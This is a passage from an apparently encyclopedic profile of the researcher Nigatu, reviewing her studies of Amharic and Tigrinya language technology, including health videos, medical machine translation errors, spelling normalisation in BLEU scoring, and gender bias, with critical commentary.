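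Nigatu made a similar argument about harm with Zeerak Talat, a researcher at Edinburgh University. In November 2024, they presented a short paper, *A Capabilities Approach to Studying Bias and Harm in Language Technologies*, at a workshop on bias in language technology in Amsterdam. The paper proposes that researchers judge a technology by what people can do with it in their circumstances, not only by whether it is available to them.

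The idea comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who developed the capabilities approach as a way to think about well-being. A capability is something a person can do or be if they choose, and a functioning is a capability that they have realised. Whether a capability becomes a functioning depends on "conversion factors", such as the person's health, income or surroundings. A city may have buses, for example, but a disability may prevent someone from using them, so counting the buses would not show who can use them.

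Nigatu and Talat gave two main reasons for applying the approach to language technology. First, adapting English systems for other languages may carry over harms that researchers have at least measured in English, and safeguards that work in English may fail. Second, researchers who test for those harms tend to overlook what speakers need and the forms of bias in those speakers' societies. Nigatu and Talat therefore proposed asking whether a community can use a technology, what limits its choice to do so, which other technologies people could use, what people need, and which harms nobody is measuring. The community would decide what matters, following one of Sen's methods, instead of using a list drawn up by researchers.

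They did not work through a case, but the Wikipedia study contains one. Wikipedia has a Tigrinya edition that anyone may edit. The language teacher Nigatu observed had a computer and an account, but keyboard and VPN problems kept him from publishing anything. An assessment of capabilities would record that he could not contribute to the encyclopedia, which an inventory of resources would only list as available in Tigrinya.

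The most serious difficulty is measuring capabilities. Researchers can use an error rate to compare two systems or check whether one has improved, but Nigatu and Talat offered no equivalent for capabilities. If each community draws up its own list of capabilities, results from different places may not be comparable. Members of a community may also disagree about what belongs on the list, and the most influential may speak for everyone else. For instance, the women in the YouTube study might have different priorities from religious leaders or the government.

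Researchers could still apply the approach by measuring whether people complete a task they chose themselves, such as publishing an article, and reporting the results by sex, income or place. Gialdini (2026), in *Language and capabilities*, applied the approach to linguistic justice as part of a book that develops an index for language policy. Anyone building such an index still has to decide whose priorities to count.

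### Exploitation as the root cause

Talat and Nigatu turned from measurement to causes in an essay for the 2024 Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh, a United Nations meeting on internet policy. The essay appeared in a collection about AI and the "Global Majority", a term for people of African, Asian, Indigenous and Latin American descent. Springer published the collection as a book in 2026, according to CyberBRICS's *Pre-print AI From the Global Majority*.

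In *Exploitation All the Way Down*, Talat and Nigatu argued that these users have in common their exploitation and disregard by large technology companies and by states outside the Global Majority, which they saw as an extension of colonial exploitation. Much of their evidence concerned content moderators. Companies hire moderators in African and Asian countries, often through contractors, to look at traumatic material for low pay. Some of these workers also labelled data for ChatGPT's safeguards, but ChatGPT worked poorly in African languages and was not available in Ethiopia until November 2023. Many people in these workers' communities therefore could not benefit from the product the workers had helped make safe.

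The essay cited offline violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia that moderation failures on Facebook had made worse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cited Amnesty International's 2023 finding that Meta, Facebook's owner, had failed to detect and respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms amplified them.

Stricter enforcement of content rules would not solve the whole problem. Talat and Nigatu described how Facebook removed a picture of village children swimming in a pond because it broke a rule against child nudity, although children there commonly swim naked. They also compared two Ethiopian women, a migrant domestic worker in the Middle East and a software engineer in the United States. Both find the same sexual videos when they search in Amharic, and removing the videos would protect both. But the domestic worker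 may have been looking for medical advice, which removing the videos would not provide.

From such cases they concluded that people should not have to choose between surveillance and no protection. They wanted designers and policymakers to support the ways people already protect themselves, such as keeping separate accounts, and to involve communities in designing AI tools. They warned against simply extending rules made for Western countries to everyone else.

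The essay is less convincing when it treats exploitation as the single root of these harms. A company that underpays moderators gains from their work, but one that hires no Amharic-speaking moderators may just not care about a small market. Spending or regulation would address that neglect, while better working conditions would not. Removing the profit motive would not be enough either, since Wikipedia has none and still served Tigrinya contributors badly. Talat and Nigatu do mention neglect alongside exploitation, and they could reply that both reflect who holds power. But that reply makes unequal power the common cause instead of exploitation, and it fits better with their insistence that the harms differ greatly between communities.

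Nigatu presented the essay online at the forum. According to the captions of the session, IGF's *Data and AI Governance from the Global Majority* (2024), she criticised the role of capitalism in content moderation and asked whether users could hold power instead. Neither she nor Talat explained how such a system would work or who would pay for it. Nigatu did not comment on AI alignment or catastrophic risk in these papers or at the forum.

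## Health information, translation and work with Ethiopian researchers, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Nigatu turned to health information in two studies, one on what people find when they search for it in Amharic or Tigrinya and the other on what happens when software translates it from English. Other papers that year covered spelling, gender bias and speech recognition, and several came from work with students and researchers from Ethiopia.

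### Health searches on YouTube and TikTok

For *Into the Void* (2025), Nigatu, Abdelkadir and colleagues searched YouTube and TikTok for information on about 35 health conditions, including tuberculosis, diabetes, measles and depression. They presented the study at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. For YouTube, native speakers wrote 219 queries in Amharic and 246 in Tigrinya about prevention, symptoms, treatment and cures, including variants for different spellings and names. Together, the top ten results for each query contained 1,560 different videos. TikTok's research tool accepted only keywords, so the researchers searched there for the names of the conditions and collected 397 videos from the last three months of 2024.

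They used topic modelling, which picks out groups of words that tend to occur together, on the videos' titles and descriptions to find the main subjects. Food and natural remedies featured heavily on both sites. TikTok's results were more specific, with words such as "ginger" and "lemon juice", and the Amharic ones also included "devil" and "evil spell". Religious videos came up mostly in searches about mental health. A question about anxiety medications returned a prayer video more than an hour and a half long, with 1.8 million views.

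The researchers then rated 50 of the most-viewed videos with the CRAP test (currency, reliability, authority and purpose). Only two cited sources. The researchers followed links to the creators' other accounts and confirmed that five were doctors, but neither site had verified any of the creators as a medical source. One of these doctors warned viewers about impostors who used the doctor's picture and channel name to take money for medicine they never intended to send.

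Doctors in Ethiopia would have had trouble getting verified on YouTube. Its application process for health professionals covered about ten countries, none of them in Africa. In other countries, organisations such as accredited hospitals and government departments could send a request, which might take months to have any effect.

The CRAP test measures whether a source looks credible, so a video can fail it and still give sound advice. Only one person rated each video, so the level of agreement between raters is unknown. The finding about sources and verification depends less on judgement than the other findings, since anyone can check whether a video cites a source.

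Some results had little to do with the query, which Nigatu and colleagues attributed partly to search systems that handle the two languages badly. The Amharic term for anaemia, *dem manes* (literally "blood decline"), resembles the term for blood pressure, *dem bezat*, and searches for anaemia returned videos about blood pressure. Searches for HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, returned videos about computer viruses. When the researchers asked in Amharic how to cure syphilis, they repeatedly got videos in Arabic and English, possibly because few people make Amharic videos on a taboo subject.

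The second cause was creators who, intentionally or not, spread unproven remedies for serious illnesses. One video in the results for breast cancer promised a "fruit that kills cancer after just a few minutes". The third was deliberate manipulation. A video about the evil eye appeared in the results for meningitis, and its description included hashtags for popular television shows and the names of politicians. Nigatu had seen the same tactic in her earlier study of sexual videos on YouTube.

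The researchers introduced the term "data horizon" to describe this situation. It builds on "data void", Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd's term for search terms that return few results, which lets manipulators fill them with their own material. A data horizon is the boundary just before a void, where results become less relevant and reliable because of how the system works, even if nobody is exploiting it. The researchers listed five conditions that create one: little digital material in the language, a subject where bad information is dangerous, no good way to verify creators, the use of social media as a search engine, and a cultural setting the platform was not designed for. People usually discover voids only after someone has exploited them, so the researchers hoped that looking for these conditions would give an earlier warning.

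The boundary between a horizon and a void is hard to locate in practice. The researchers wrote that active manipulation has not begun at the horizon, yet they listed manipulation with hashtags among the signs of one. They also gave no way to measure whether a search was approaching a void or already in one, and no overall rate of mismatched results. The five conditions are still useful as a checklist for deciding which languages and subjects to examine.

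They recommended that platforms ask creators to state their credentials, encourage them to cite sources, and add links to bodies such as the World Health Organization. They did not want platforms to punish doctors who were already making videos with few resources. Because many people watched religious videos about mental health, they also suggested working with religious leaders, one of whom had told viewers that he did not oppose medical help.

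### Translating medical text

People who cannot find health information in their own language may translate it from English, and some doctors use Google Translate when no interpreter is available. Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues tested how safe this was for Amharic and Tigrinya in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, which they presented at EMNLP in November 2025.

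The researchers used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into each language. Half came from WHO documents for the general public and half from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries, which tell patients about their diagnosis and treatment. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how much clinical harm it could cause, on a scale from none to life-threatening. A physician who spoke both languages checked their ratings.

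They sorted the errors into six types:

| Type of error | English text | Meaning of the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Medical terms and procedures | Antibiotics | Insecticide |
| Omission | Strict non-weight bearing | Strict weight bearing |
| Words with several meanings | Stool | A small chair |
| Word order and tense | You required a transfusion | You will require a transfusion |
| Figurative language | Aim to wean down this medication | Aim to cut off breasts |
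| Units of measurement | 5 pounds | 5 kilograms |

Medical terms caused most of the high-risk and life-threatening errors. Google Translate, for example, repeatedly turned "antibiotics" into "insecticide" in Tigrinya, so one patient's instructions said the hospital had given the patient insecticide through a drip and was sending them home with more to swallow. Omissions were also dangerous, because the missing word could be "not" or the name of a drug.

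Across the two languages, 46.6% of the translated discharge sentences failed to keep the original meaning, compared with 38.5% of the WHO sentences. The discharge sentences also had more life-threatening errors. The researchers chose the sentences to include a wide range of errors, so these percentages do not measure how often Google Translate fails in ordinary use. They translated candidate sentences into Amharic or Tigrinya and back into English, and included some that came back very different from the original. They also considered how many medical terms each sentence contained.

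A smaller pilot shows the gap between languages more clearly. The researchers translated 50 randomly chosen discharge sentences into five languages. Of the Arabic translations, 96% had only clinically insignificant errors, compared with 80% of the Hindi ones. The Bengali, Amharic and Tigrinya translations all had some life-threatening errors.

Nigatu and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce the errors without changing Google Translate. First, they had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, reword the English to make it clearer before translation. This fixed some units of measurement and ambiguous words but sometimes added false details. In one sentence, "stump" became "remaining part of your hand", although the original had not said which limb. Second, they translated the English into Arabic and then into the target language. Arabic is related to both target languages, and Google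 Translate handles it well. This helped with a sentence about a disease "progressing", which direct translation had changed to say the disease was improving.

Both methods produced more error-free translations and fewer life-threatening errors. In the discharge sentences, rewording reduced the share of high-risk errors in Amharic by 3.6 percentage points, and translating through Arabic reduced it in Tigrinya by 6.8 points. The researchers still concluded that neither method was effective enough, because life-threatening errors remained. Neither could supply a medical term the translation system lacked, and "antibiotics" was still translated as "insecticide" in Tigrinya. Clearer wording could make such a mistake more dangerous, because a patient might have no reason to doubt a fluent instruction to take insecticide.

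The researchers suggested building dictionaries of medical terms to train translation systems, and testing each medical use separately. Their results apply to Google Translate at the time of the study. They also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a few Amharic sentences and found its translations poor, but that is weak evidence about newer models.

### Letters that share a sound

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most translation research relies on automatic scores. The most common is BLEU, which compares a system's output with a human translation and scores it from 0 to 100. Google Translate's Amharic versions of the WHO sentences scored 47.8. BLEU gives no extra weight to mistakes that could harm a patient, and it can penalise a correct translation.

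Amharic speakers pronounce አ, ኣ, ዐ and ዓ identically, so they may write the word for "eye" as ዓይን or አይን. BLEU treats the two spellings as different words.

Suppose the reference is a five-word sentence that begins with ዓይን, and a system produces the same sentence with አይን. BLEU measures the proportion of the output's single words and runs of two, three and four words that also appear in the reference. Here the proportions are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. The fourth root of their product, 1/5, is about 0.669, so the sentence scores 66.9. If a program first replaces every ዓ with አ in both sentences, they become identical and the score rises to 100, even though the system's translation is the same.

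Researchers call this replacement homophone normalisation. Many apply it to both the training text and the text they score. Belay, Tonja and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Normalization for Bi-directional Amharic-English Neural Machine Translation*, compared systems trained with and without it and reported that normalisation raised the BLEU score by 3.09 points.

Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2025) argued against the practice in *A Case Against Implicit Standards*, also presented at EMNLP. Three of the 2022 researchers, including Tonja, were co-authors. A system trained on merged letters never learns the other spellings, so the researchers who prepare its data establish a spelling standard that Amharic speakers have not agreed on. Amharic Wikipedia contributors had disagreed about this question. The merged letters may also distinguish words in other languages that use the script. In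 Tigrinya, ዓይን means "eye" but አይን means nothing. In Ge'ez, the religious language that gave the script its name, ሰረገ means "to hold a wedding" and ሠረገ means "to get inside".

The researchers proposed training on the original spelling and merging the letters only afterwards, in both the output and the reference, to calculate the score. They tested this on a small system that they trained from scratch and on NLLB, an existing multilingual model from Meta that they trained further. They also applied it to an earlier system from Belay and colleagues. These are the BLEU scores for translation from English into Amharic:

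| System | Original spelling | Letters merged before training | Letters merged only for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 12.32 | 9.31 | 12.56 |
| NLLB | 19.09 | 19.71 | 19.78 |
| Belay and colleagues | 13.51 | Not tested | 14.54 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because the researchers merged the letters in the reference for both. Merging only for scoring did much better for the system trained from scratch and made almost no difference for NLLB. So in these tests, removing the variant spellings from the training text had no benefit. The gain from 13.51 to 14.54 shows how much spelling differences had lowered the original score, not that the translations improved. The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary text, because the researchers chose Amharic test sentences with at least nine of these letters.

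The evidence that merging harms related languages is less consistent. The researchers trained their Amharic systems further on Tigrinya or Ge'ez. For the system trained from scratch, starting from Amharic with its original spelling gave the best Tigrinya score, 12.16, compared with 10.67 after merging letters with the same sound. With NLLB, the Tigrinya scores were nearly equal. NLLB scored higher on Ge'ez after training on merged Amharic, 6.33 against 5.22, but all the Ge'ez scores were very low. Nigatu and colleagues ran each test once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

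They also warned that merging letters for search would require people to use the standard spelling. That need not happen if the search engine merges the letters in queries as well as in documents, because people could then use any of the spellings. Nigatu had proposed something similar for Wikipedia's search. The objection is stronger for translation and other systems that write text, because they would spread the chosen spelling to their readers.

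### Gender bias, knowledge graphs and speech

In several papers, Nigatu examined how language technology treats women. In 2024 Nigatu and seven other researchers prepared 2,400 gender-balanced sentences for testing translation into Amharic, Tigrinya and Afan Oromo. Human evaluators found gender bias in 72% of the Amharic sentences, 80% of the Tigrinya and 93% of the Afan Oromo.

Some of the bias may come from the text used to train translation systems. In *Evaluating Machine Translation Datasets for Low-Web Data Languages*, Nigatu, Mamo and colleagues (2025) examined collections of this text in the same three languages. The text named more men than women, used masculine verb forms more often than feminine ones, and contained stereotypes. Harmful and toxic depictions of women were most prominent in the language with the most data. Three languages are too few to show that larger collections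 are generally worse, but the finding is evidence that collecting more text will not solve the problem by itself.

Nigatu and colleagues also found that the training collections were heavy in political and religious text, while the test collections focused on news, health and sport. A system could therefore learn mostly from sermons and political writing and then be tested on medical advice. This would fit the mistakes in the healthcare study, where "orthopoxvirus", the group of viruses that includes smallpox, became "Orthodox" in Amharic.

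In *Examining the Cultural Encoding of Gender Bias in LLMs for Low-Resourced African Languages* (2025), Abigail Oppong, Nigatu and Chinasa T. Okolo compared Amharic with Twi, a Ghanaian language. Amharic marks gender in its grammar and Twi does not, so bias can enter at different points. A system translating an English sentence about a doctor into Amharic may have to choose a masculine or feminine verb, while one translating from Twi into English may have to choose between "he" and "she". The researchers tested language models on translation, sentence completion and image generation, and considered how culture and social structures, as well as grammar, affect the results.

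In 2025, Nigatu, Chasins and three other colleagues built mRAKL, a system that fills gaps in knowledge graphs (databases of facts and the links between them). It turns each missing fact into a question and looks up text that might answer it. With ideal search results, this improved accuracy by up to 8.79 percentage points in Amharic and 4.92 in Tigrinya. In a 2025 paper on Amharic speech recognition, Nigatu and Hanan Aldarmaki converted transcripts from other languages into a different script. They found that the best training data had a similar mix of letters to the Amharic test data, whether or not the languages were related.

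### Students and collaborators in Ethiopia

Nigatu's teaching in Addis Ababa led to some of this research. Bontu Fufa Balcha, who took Nigatu's 2023 course there, worked with her on evaluating language models. They presented the project that year at Black in AI and Widening NLP, two workshops that support researchers from underrepresented groups. Balcha later co-wrote the study of translation datasets with seven others. Nigatu also signed up as a teaching assistant for the 2023 session of AddisCoder, a summer programme that teaches programming to Ethiopian secondary school students, and helped edit the proceedings of the 2024 Widening NLP workshop.

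In 2024 the FAccT conference selected Nigatu for an award from its diversity, equity and inclusion programme. She said she would use the money to support two undergraduates and two master's students, all women at Addis Ababa Institute of Technology, in a year of research on machine translation. She had used an earlier fellowship to build a library in Ethiopia.

She also worked on the history of Ethiopian languages with Elleni Sisay Temesgen, then a master's student at Addis Ababa University. In 2025, Temesgen, Nigatu and Fitsum Assamnew Andargie presented a short paper on cognates at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. Cognates are words in related languages that descend from the same older word, such as English "father" and German "Vater". The researchers collected words with related meanings from a dictionary of Ge'ez, Tigrinya and Amharic, and linguists identified the cognates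 and reconstructed their likely ancestors. The researchers then tested three automatic methods for finding cognates, and used GPT-4o and other models to try to reconstruct the ancestral words. A program that did this well could save linguists time, but researchers would still need the linguists' reconstructions to check its answers.

Nigatu passed her qualifying examination in late 2024 and became a PhD candidate. Her November 2025 EMNLP papers listed her affiliation as UC Berkeley. In June 2026 her online biography still described her as a PhD candidate there, but its latest news was from around early 2025, so her position may have changed.
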